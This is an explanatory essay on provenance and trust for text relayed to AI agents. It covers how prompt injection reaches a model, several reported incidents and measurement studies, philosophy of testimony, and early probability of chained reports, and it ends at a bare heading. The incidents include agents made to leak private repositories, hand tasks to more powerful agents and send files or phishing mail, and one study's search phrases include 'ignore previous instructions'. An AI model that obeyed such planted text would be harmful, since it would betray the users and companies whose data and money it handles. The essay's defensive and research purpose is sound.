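# Provenance and trust for information relayed between AI agents and tools

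## How can a stranger's text come to steer an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that reads content, decides what to do and acts by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, open a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, keeps track of state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. This last ability makes an agent's mistakes more serious than a chatbot's, because an agent that misreads a web page may send a payment rather than just give the user a bad answer.

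Most of the text an AI agent works from comes from web pages, emails, shared files, database records and other agents rather than from its user, and the party that delivers a piece of text often didn't write it. Provenance is the record of where content came from and what people or programs have done to it since. It matters because an agent has to decide whether to believe the claims in any text it receives and whether to follow the instructions. Discussions of AI security tend to treat these as one question, although the answers can differ for the same email.

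### How outside text reaches the model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a continuation. The rest of an agent is software around that step. The software starts the sequence with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, then adds the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model's continuation is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the sequence and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a final answer. After a dozen rounds, tool results may make up most of the sequence, and the user's request may be a single line near the top.

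Documents come in by the same route. A search program picks passages that look relevant to the request from a document store, and the software pastes them into the sequence. Messages from other agents and the agent's own notes from earlier sessions are also added to the end of the sequence as text. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change what it does weeks later in an unrelated session.

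The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, made it much easier to connect tools to agents. Before it, a developer who wanted an assistant to work with a calendar, a code repository and a payroll system wrote a separate connector for each. With MCP, somebody writes one program per service, called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can use it. The server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The agent's software gives the model that list, passes the model's calls to the server and returns the results.

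MCP standardises how servers deliver results, but it does not require them to record who wrote the text inside a result. A comment by a project's owner therefore arrives in the same format as one by somebody who opened an account that morning. The model also reads tool descriptions written by whoever runs the server. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that an agent cannot tell from a legitimate one, whose operator hides instructions in the tool descriptions to extract private data.

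Ordinary software mostly keeps commands and data apart. Database programmers learned to do this after attackers typed fragments of database commands into web forms and badly written sites ran them. The programmers' solution was to send the command to the database first and the form entries separately, so that the database never treats an entry as a command, but language models have no equivalent. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports an explanation from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit. Fogel said that models process their input as a single token sequence, and that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for the system prompt, the user's query and the content an agent retrieves.

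Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the user's turn ends and a tool result begins, and they train models to follow them. But the markers are just more input, and a model follows them only because it was trained to. An attacker can keep trying different wordings until one gets the model to ignore the markers.

Having the model ignore all outside text would not help either. Microsoft points out, in an account of its own defences, that people put text into a model's input to influence its output. A user who asks for a summary of an email wants the email to shape the summary. The problem arises when the email also leads the agent to act in ways the user never asked for.

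In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent obeys them as if they came from a principal, a party whose instructions it should follow, such as its user. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat. Microsoft notes that the indirect technique needs no special file format and works with plain text files, web pages, emails, shared documents and tool output. An attacker can hide the instructions from human readers by using white text on a white background.

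### The supplier's new bank account

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The assistant needs the payment details, so it calls on a mail agent, which reads the inbox and writes a summary. In one of the emails, someone outside the company writes that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The mail agent includes a line about this in the summary, and the assistant goes to make the payment.

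The *origin* of a piece of content is the party that wrote or controls it. A *relayer* is the tool, document store or agent that passes it on. Here the origin is whoever sent the email, and the mail server, the mail-reading tool and the mail agent are relayers. To the assistant, though, the line about the bank account appears to come from the mail agent. The user chose that agent, it runs inside the company's own systems, and it has a good record of accurate summaries. These facts are reason to think that such an email arrived, but not that the supplier has changed banks.

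The payment can now go wrong in two ways. The email may contain an order addressed to AI agents, perhaps in invisible text, to pay at once and keep quiet about the change, and the assistant may obey it. Or the email may be a polite notice that gives a false account number but no orders to the assistant. If the assistant believes the notice, it does exactly what its user asked but uses the wrong number, so it would pay the fraudster even if it had learned never to take orders from an email.

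Fraud using false bank details long predates AI agents. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre counts it among the most common cyber threats to small firms. Criminals break into a genuine email account or impersonate one, often a supplier's or an executive's, and ask for a payment or a change of bank details. Small businesses are good targets because their approvals often rely on trust and email rather than an independent check. An AI assistant that makes payments based on an inbox summary also lacks that check, and it acts faster than a person.

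Fraudsters also forge the record of who forwarded a message. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes a campaign of more than a million emails in early August 2026, in which the senders posed as top executives and told accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. To make the request look routine, they included a fabricated thread in which the supposed chief executive forwarded invoices from a well-known software vendor. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reported in September that a fake thread can also deceive an AI summarizer. The attack uses no hidden text, so a filter that looks for invisible text would not detect it.

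### Authenticity, integrity, accuracy and authority

"Can the assistant trust this email?" is too coarse a question to answer because it covers at least four properties, and an email can have any of them without the others.

| Property | What it means | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The message comes from the party it appears to come from | The supplier really sent the email |
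| Integrity | Nobody has altered the message on the way | The account number is the one the sender typed |
| Accuracy | What the message states is true | The supplier really has changed banks |
| Authority | The sender is entitled to command this action | The sender may order the assistant to make a payment |

A fraudster's email can arrive unaltered, so it has integrity, but that doesn't show that its sender is genuine or its contents are true. If a criminal breaks into a supplier's account, a false email sent from it will still pass every check on the sending address. A message can also be accurate without these other properties, as when a stranger forwards true news of the supplier's move.

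A source's authority depends on whether the assistant is deciding what to believe or whose instructions to follow. A supplier is the best possible source on its own bank details, so a message that certainly comes from the supplier is good reason to believe the new account number. But it gives the assistant no reason to obey a line telling it to pay today, because only the user, or someone the user has put in charge, can give that order. The user has full authority over the assistant but can still be wrong about the account number.

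Microsoft describes a case in which an attacker injects instructions into an agent that can send email for its user, and the agent sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages are authentic in that they come from the user's own account, so they pass the standard checks against forged senders, but the user did not authorise them.

People often propose digital signatures as the remedy for doubtful messages. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software reduces the message to a short fingerprint and combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the key and the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

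A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this text, which establishes its integrity. It establishes authenticity only if the key belongs to the party the reader has in mind and nobody has stolen it, and the signature alone cannot show either. It does not show that the text is accurate, since people can sign lies. It also does not show that the signer has authority over the agent, because the right to give orders comes from the relation between them.

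Many mail servers already sign outgoing mail in the name of the sender's domain. In the supplier example, a fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from the supplier's can validly sign every message, and a criminal inside the supplier's real account gets the supplier's real signature. A genuine signed notice from three years ago also still verifies today, even if the supplier has since changed banks.

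The mail agent's summary is a new text, so the supplier's signature no longer matches it. The mail agent could sign the summary, but that signature would show only that the mail agent wrote it and would give no information about the stranger whose claim it repeats. Security researchers call it laundering when an outsider's words gain the trust placed in whoever relays them.

### Three incidents

In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a Swiss AI security company, showed how a stranger could steer a coding agent through GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone with an account can post an "issue" (a bug report or request) on a public one. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on a public repository whose owner also had private ones. When the owner asked the agent to look through the open issues, the agent fetched the text through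 the server and followed the instructions. It read the private repositories and published details from them in a proposed code change that anybody could view. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released days earlier.

GitHub's server was genuine, had the owner's permission, and delivered the issue exactly as the stranger wrote it, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the flaw was in how the whole agent system combined a stranger's text with access to private data.

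In the next case, an agent relayed the text. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests, and its AI agents can find one another and hand over tasks. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a user with few permissions could write instructions into an ordinary record. When a more senior employee later had a harmless agent process that record, the agent read the instructions and assigned a more powerful agent to carry them out. The powerful agent could read and change records and send email, and it acted with the permissions of the employee who had started the session, not those of the person who wrote the text.

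Costello's attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. It relied on default settings that placed agents in the same team and let them discover each other. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. That reply makes some sense, because customers pay for agents that can delegate work. But the powerful agent received the request from a legitimate agent on its team, so an identity check would have passed. Experiments on how far agents trust one another suggest that the pattern is not limited to one vendor.

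Both of those were demonstrations by researchers, but the 2026 case comes from live fraud and is close to the supplier example. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of false invoices with hidden instructions for AI agents, which the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders impersonated a North American cybersecurity company, billed about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They wrote mostly to financial controllers, under the names of the target company's founders or chief executive, and added invented reply chains. A person who opened the email saw a standard invoice scam. The instructions for email agents were hidden in characters that do not show on a screen and in a part of the message styled to take up no space.

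The same email therefore contained a false claim for anyone who would believe it and an instruction for any agent that would obey it. Sublime's sighting is evidence of an attempt, but it does not establish that an agent complied. Mail assistants can comply, as researchers showed in June 2025 when they disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to Hive Security, Copilot processed a crafted email during a routine summary of the mailbox and sent the user's files to an attacker's server, although the user never opened the message. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda, another email security company, has also found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

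### How common injection attempts are

The best measurement so far covers public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, then sorted the matches into groups and reviewed them by hand. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. Many of the rest were harmless, such as tutorials or news articles about prompt injection.

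The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. This count is best treated as a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses injections worded differently, and a public archive excludes mailboxes and private documents.

In four cases out of five, the site's own operator had placed the injection. Third parties had placed the other 2,344 in job postings, marketplace listings and comments, so the site was relaying someone else's text, as GitHub did. This smaller group matters more for relayed trust, because an agent that checks only which site it is visiting will attribute the stranger's text to the site.

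Most of the injections also don't try to steal data. Khodayari and colleagues added targeted searches of two other databases, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted the injections by purpose, putting some in more than one category. Of these, 8,894 aimed to disrupt AI systems, mainly by making them produce garbage; 4,093 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material; 3,096 tried to expose bots; and 13 tried to extract data. Many came from website owners trying to resist scrapers.

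The injections seldom work. The same researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models handled pages containing them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker intended, peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure preserved. A relayer that strips a page to plain text apparently removes cues that help a model tell an injected instruction from the rest of the page. But the injections were crude one-liners, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so the low success rate is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker with a particular target could do.

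Counts like these also vary with the definition of an injection. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned the headers of 217 million web responses for the security vendor Signals Corps. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Andrews found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but classed only 30 cases as injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues treated every header that matched one of their phrases as an injection, and counted more than 5,000 in their Common Crawl sample. Their larger sample explains some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in how the researchers defined an injection and what they counted as a single case.

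Google ran a similar scan on several releases of the same archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its analysts judged most of what they saw to be pranks and experiments, with little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had already published, but they expected both scale and skill to grow. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that by July the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

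There are fewer figures for email, the channel in the supplier example. Microsoft's Defender mail filter caught almost 10,000 injection attempts in four weeks and now quarantines such messages as phishing, according to Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, a November news item for the email site SMTPedia. That count excludes attempts the filter missed, and it comes without the total number of emails checked. The August invoice campaign that Smalley described, which Microsoft's researchers also uncovered, involved more than a million emails. The periods and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a mail agent in 2026 was probably far more likely to receive an email that openly lied about an invoice than one containing a hidden instruction to pay it.

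## When is a hearer entitled to take a speaker's word?

A mail agent that reads a false notice about a bank account faces an old problem, because it cannot check the claim by looking. Philosophers call such claims testimony. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), Axel Gelfert applies the word to every case in which people form beliefs from what others tell them, including newspaper reports, a doctor's diagnosis and a stranger's directions. Most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge this way, but they disagree about what a hearer needs before taking a speaker's word. Their theories cover only claims, since orders are neither true nor false.

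### Evidence or a presumption of trust

Reductionists think the hearer needs evidence. As Nick Leonard explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, which do not themselves rest on testimony, and has no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a belief or doubt that counts against the testimony, and it is undefeated if nothing else the hearer knows cancels it. The entry's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that defeaters include doubts the hearer ought to have, given the evidence, as well as doubts the hearer does have, so a hearer can't avoid a defeater by failing to notice it.

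The view gets its name because it reduces testimony to other sources of knowledge. The hearer perceives the words, remembers how similar reports turned out and infers that this one is probably true. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume in the eighteenth century.

Global reductionists say a hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says he has bought a puppy, the hearer reasons that people mostly say true things, so he probably has. Tony Coady, an Australian philosopher, raised two objections. First, a hearer may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and Carly's to check Bill's, so the checking either goes in a circle or never ends. Second, nobody has time to confirm enough of history, medicine and biology in person to show that testimony on those subjects is generally true. Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, added that "testimony in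 general" is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability, since people are very reliable about their own taste in music and less so about politics.

Fricker defends local reductionism, the view that a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this subject and occasion. This avoids the circle, since anyone can visit the friend and see the puppy, and after a few visits the friend has a track record. But a three-year-old has no track record for her parents and still seems to learn from them. A tourist who asks a passer-by for directions to a hotel also knows nothing about the speaker. Tim Kenyon, another reductionist, replies that the tourist can draw on the context, for instance that passers-by rarely gain anything by misdirecting tourists. This reply works well for directions, but it makes the tourist's justification depend on what the speaker stands to gain, which becomes important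 when the subject is money.

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people say, and loses it only if there is a reason for doubt that has not itself been answered. Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. Modern versions rely less on theology. Coady and others argue that a shared language could never have become established unless most statements in it were true, because children learn what words mean from people who use them truthfully. The philosopher Tyler Burge compares testimony with memory, which preserves content within one person as language preserves it between people. He holds that a hearer may "accept as true something that is presented as true and that is intelligible" unless there are stronger reasons not to.

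Critics say that a presumptive right to believe speakers licenses gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Jennifer Lackey imagines somebody who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report and no reason to believe it. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that only hearers who watch for reasons to doubt what they are told have the presumptive right. This answers the blogger example, because an alert reader knows that anonymous websites are often unreliable. It helps less with the notebook, because nobody knows what would make an alien's report suspicious. It also brings non-reductionists closer to reductionists, since both now expect the hearer to keep watch. But non-reductionists still allow a hearer who finds no evidence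 either way to believe the speaker, and reductionists do not.

Several philosophers combine the two views. Fricker herself exempts young children from the demand for reasons. Lackey holds that the hearer needs only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. John Greco lets the rule depend on the purpose of the exchange. Croce (2022) explains in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions* that Greco thinks a community must both check information that comes in from outside, which he calls gatekeeping, and pass around information it already has, which he calls distributing. A detective who questions a witness is gatekeeping and needs evidence that the witness is truthful. A child whose mother says there is milk in the fridge is receiving distributed information and can simply believe her.

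Croce objects that Greco never settles where a community ends. If the witness and the detective both count as members of the same city, the witness is only distributing what one member already knew, and the detective's duty to check disappears. Croce also argues that reductionists and non-reductionists can each handle these cases without Greco's two functions. The objection about boundaries seems right, but a company that runs AI agents still has to draw one somewhere.

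### Must every speaker in a chain know?

Suppose a claim passes from one speaker to another before it reaches the hearer. On the transmission view, a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. Its defenders again compare testimony to memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew.

Lackey's best-known counterexample is a creationist teacher. Stella does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks and teaches her class what is in them. Her pupils believe her and now seem to know this fact about evolution, although Stella herself doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it.

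Some defenders, including Michael Dummett, Fricker and Burge, have moved the requirement to the start of the chain. On their version, the first speaker must know the claim in some way other than testimony. Stella's case fits, since the biologists behind the textbooks presumably knew it that way. Another of Lackey's cases challenges this version too. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. Persia is the first speaker in this chain, and her belief is true, but she isn't entitled to it because she has no good reason to dismiss the doctor's warning. She therefore doesn't know that she saw a badger. Fred hasn't heard about the drops and has good reason to trust her, so Lackey says he does know. A defender could insist that Fred doesn't know either, and intuitions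 about his case are less firm than those about Stella's pupils.

Lackey also argues that a speaker's knowledge is not enough to give the hearer knowledge. In her example, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully announces that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but Quinn would have believed him even with strong evidence that he was lying, so Lackey denies that Quinn knows. An assistant that would accept any account number in a mail agent's summary is in the same position as Quinn, even when the number is right.

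Stella's pupils learn from her because she repeats the textbook accurately, whether or not she believes it, so a relayer with no beliefs at all might pass on knowledge in the same way. But if the textbook's author had been lying, Stella's accuracy would not have helped the pupils. How much doubt each extra speaker adds is a question for probability theory.

### Vigilance towards the source and the content

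Psychologists can study what hearers actually do, as distinct from what they are entitled to do. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger is that a speaker gains from whatever message produces the desired effect, whether or not it is true. They are less concerned about incompetence, since other people are wrong about as often as the hearer is.

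"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) compares conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also monitor other people's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. The comparison also suggests a problem for the claim that hearers trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it, because a hearer who wasn't already watching would not notice those circumstances.

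The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found evidence that people believe statements automatically. In one experiment, participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When Gilbert's team distracted participants during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

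A hearer can be vigilant about the source of a message and about its content. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) summarises the distinction as asking who is speaking versus asking whether what they say is internally consistent. In the supplier example, source vigilance would mean checking whether the email came from the supplier, and content vigilance would mean noticing that the new account is in a country where the supplier has no office. Either check can fail, the first if an attacker has hijacked the supplier's mailbox and the second if the lie is carefully written.

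Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber doubt that hearers are good enough at this for it to matter, citing psychological evidence that people are poor at telling when a statement is false. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied to Michaelian that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. If Sperber is right, Reid's match between truthful speakers and trusting hearers lasts only while liars risk exposure.

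### An AI agent as the hearer

The presumptive right therefore depends on conditions that an agent can't take for granted. Most text on the web is probably sincere, but that matters little when an attacker chooses which agents to write to and what to tell them. Unlike the passer-by, who did not seek out the tourist, the sender of a false invoice seeks out people who can pay it and picks the wording most likely to work.

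Accountability is also weaker. A colleague who lies about a payment may lose their job, but a fraudster using a disposable email address loses only that address. An agent that keeps no record of past dealings can't take a sender's earlier lie into account, and other companies' agents won't learn of it unless somebody has built a way to tell them. If Sperber is right about why speakers are honest, people who publish on the web will be least honest towards readers who never check.

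Even under non-reductionism, the assistant shouldn't pay the new account yet. False bank details are such a common fraud that a request to change them is a reason for doubt, even if nothing else in the message looks wrong. Under both theories, the assistant should check with the supplier by phone. The theories differ on something like a museum's opening hours, where the agent has no track record for the site and no reason for suspicion. Believing the page seems sensible, partly because hardly anyone would profit by faking it. When somebody could profit from a false claim, local reductionism is the safer guide, and Kenyon's reply about context supports it.

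Greco's two functions help explain how the supplier example goes wrong. The email brings an outsider's claim into the company, so whoever receives it should be gatekeeping. The mail agent's summary looks like distribution, in which one part of the company tells another what the company already knows, and the assistant treats it that way. But nobody checked the claim when it arrived. Croce's worry about boundaries also applies in practice here, because the inbox belongs to the company but anyone can write to it.

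The evidence on whether today's models can exercise the necessary vigilance about sources is mixed. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Every model gave more credence to the better forecaster's new forecasts, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five of the six also gave that forecaster somewhat more credence on claims about natural causes, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, but almost none on claims about spirits. Fricker would approve of giving a track record more weight on some subjects than on others.

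In another of Guan's experiments, models rated obscure New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader, with no information about the speaker except the job title. People had found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale, but ten of twelve model set-ups favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, ten of the twelve favoured the physicist. The models seem to have given higher ratings when the role matched the wording. The result may not generalise, because there were only two statements of each kind. If it does, the sender of an email could make it more credible to a model by choosing a role and wording that match.

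Pradhan and Goley tested six models' vigilance towards content using a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, for instance of customer retention. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its figure with a margin of error that was impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400. The models spotted the flaw at least 95% of the time when they were shown that claim alone and asked to review the statistics, but they mostly ignored it in the thread. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with the impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Sonnet 4.5 remarked in its reasoning that the margin was suspicious, but still gave the dissenter significant weight.

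When a prompt that named the exact checks to make lowered the models' trust in bad statistics, it also lowered their trust in good ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 0.22 for the impossible statistics and only 0.04 for the valid ones. Both studies used models behind the current best, and newer ones may do better. Still, because models can spot a flaw without acting on it, testing an agent's judgement on one claim at a time can be misleading.

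### Can a tool or a model testify?

Like a thermometer, a tool that returns a database record doesn't seem to testify. Edward Craig, a British philosopher, distinguished informants, who tell people things, from indicators, from which people can infer things. The mail-reading tool is an indicator of what is in the mailbox. The mail agent is harder to classify because it chooses its own words and answers questions about them.

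Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that no machine can testify. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert a claim is to undertake to defend it with reasons and behave accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire and carries on playing has not really asserted it. A speaker must therefore be able to bear responsibility to assert anything, and most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's statements justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. That is plausible for testimony but seems too strong for reasons in general. If a clock in an abandoned house agrees with the sun, a visitor has some reason to believe the time it shows, although nobody takes responsibility for it.

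Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that present language models can assert anything. He argues that human assertion depends on cooperation, that a cooperative speaker has a kind of respect for the listener, which is a disposition to take the listener's goal into account and act on it, and that people owe such respect in return. Almotahari thinks nobody owes it to a language model, and infers that the model has no such respect for its listeners. He suggests that people may still gain knowledge from models, as they do from reliable clocks. The argument depends heavily on the moral premise that this respect is always owed in return, which a reader could reject.

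The opposing case often begins with an airport announcement. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why it should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that if the computer's version works without cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, has since defended a category of AI testimony, which Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, describes as a middle ground between humans and technological objects. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can know, believe and want things.

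A similar dispute concerns models as hearers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models form beliefs, weigh evidence or have anything at stake. If so, it would be odd to say that they are entitled to believe something. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts much of the first paper's warning but objects to comparing a whole person, with a history and institutions, with a model without its retrieval tools, its users and the organisation that runs it. That objection has some force for agents, because the software around a model can look up a phone number or hold a payment until somebody confirms it.

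Designers may only need to ask what a system does. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google argue that a system can give justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. They also want tests of whether an agent can review the whole "epistemic supply chain" through which information reached it. But reliability is hard to establish when there are attackers. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argues that many true beliefs based on AI fall short of knowledge because they could too easily have been false, and cites image classifiers that fail when somebody alters pixels too slightly for people to see. Similarly, a mail agent's good record on ordinary mail is weak evidence of how reliably it will handle mail that an attacker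 has written for it.

The proposal that best fits relayed text is in another abstract for the UC Irvine conference, where Edward Mark treats a language model's output as an indirect report of what some speaker would say. A person may believe the output if the speaker is an authority on the subject and has asserted the claim somewhere, the model reliably reports that assertion, and the person justifiably believes that it does. In the supplier example, the mail agent can report the sender's claim reliably, but the unknown sender isn't an authority on the subject.

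Mark's conditions are harder to apply when a model answers from its training, because there may be no identifiable speaker to check. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes language models as inheriting the products of human testimony without having the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of what people say better than who said it or what evidence counted against it. An assistant that asks another model for the supplier's bank details could receive a fluent answer whose origin no one can trace.

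When an agent summarizes an email, the original is at least still in the mailbox. The company that runs the agent can accept responsibility for the accuracy of its summaries, as Sparrow and Flenady would require, but it can hardly accept responsibility for what strangers write in their emails.

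## How much is a report worth after passing through several hands?

*A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, printed anonymously in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1699, tried to answer this question with arithmetic. Historians attribute it to George Hooper, Bishop of Bath and Wells. The essay measured a report's credibility by the price of insuring it. Suppose someone hears news of a gift of £1,200 and would pay up to a sixth of that sum for insurance against the news being false. The hearer then has five sixths of certainty and may value the news at £1,000.

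If the news comes through a second reporter of the same credibility, that reporter passes on only five sixths of what the first one gave, which leaves the hearer with 25/36 of certainty, or about 69%. Hooper compared this loss to compound interest. If each reporter passes on 100/106 of what they receive, a report loses value with each reporter just as a debt loses present value with each year that payment is delayed at 6% interest. After twelve reporters, the report is as likely to be false as true.

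Certainty increases when several reporters separately confirm the same thing. If each reporter gives 5/6 of certainty, the first leaves a doubt of 1/6 and the second removes 5/6 of that doubt, so the hearer has 35/36 of certainty. Hooper thought that parallel chains could make up for much of the certainty lost along each chain. Ten separate chains, each reduced to 1/2 of certainty, would together give 1,023/1,024 if they all agreed.

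That last figure is far too high if the reporters may be saying something false. *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (Prevost and Lhuilier, 1797) explains a correction by the mathematician Johann Lambert. When two reporters agree on a yes-or-no question, either both are right or both are wrong. Hooper's rule also counts the cases in which only one of them is right, which their agreement rules out. For two reporters who are each right 5/6 of the time, the correction is small, from 35/36 to 25/26. But if each is right half the time, their agreement is still right only half the time, while Hooper's rule gives three quarters. His ten worn-out chains also stay at one half when they all agree.

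The rule makes sense when a failed report gives the hearer no information, because the claim then goes unproved only if every reporter fails. It therefore suits messages that get lost better than messages that are forged. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, treats the rule as the simplest way to combine evidence without Bayes' rule.

### Prior probability

The essay also leaves out how likely the news was before anyone reported it, and it can't account for reporters who copied one another. Laplace covers the first problem thoroughly and warns about the second in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his treatise on probability.

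Suppose someone draws one of 1,000 numbered tickets from an urn, and a witness who is right nine times in ten says it was number 437. The probability that the ticket was 437 is 90%. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness says the ball drawn was white, the probability that it was white is below 1%. A witness who gets the ticket wrong can name any of 999 other numbers and will seldom say 437, but a witness who gets a black ball wrong can only say "white". A notice that a supplier has changed banks is like the report of a white ball, because the event is rare and every false notice contains the same claim.

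For a chain of r reporters who tell the truth with probabilities p₁ to pᵣ, Laplace found that the reported ticket is the right one with probability

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × [(np₁ − 1)/(n − 1)] × … × [(npᵣ − 1)/(n − 1)]

where n is the number of tickets. When n is very large, this becomes Hooper's product. With only two tickets and two reporters at 5/6, it gives 13/18, or 72%, slightly more than Hooper's 69%, because the second reporter sometimes misreports a falsehood and so restores the truth. As the chain grows, the probability sinks towards 1/n, which is what it was before anybody spoke. A report that has passed through too many hands is therefore worthless, but it isn't evidence against the claim.

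Laplace also showed that two witnesses who report the same ticket drawn from many are almost certainly right, since independent liars would rarely pick the same number. He added that this probability drops sharply if the liars "have been able to hear one another". Two emails that give the same new account number corroborate each other only if they actually come from two senders and neither got the number from the other.

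### A chain of two reporters

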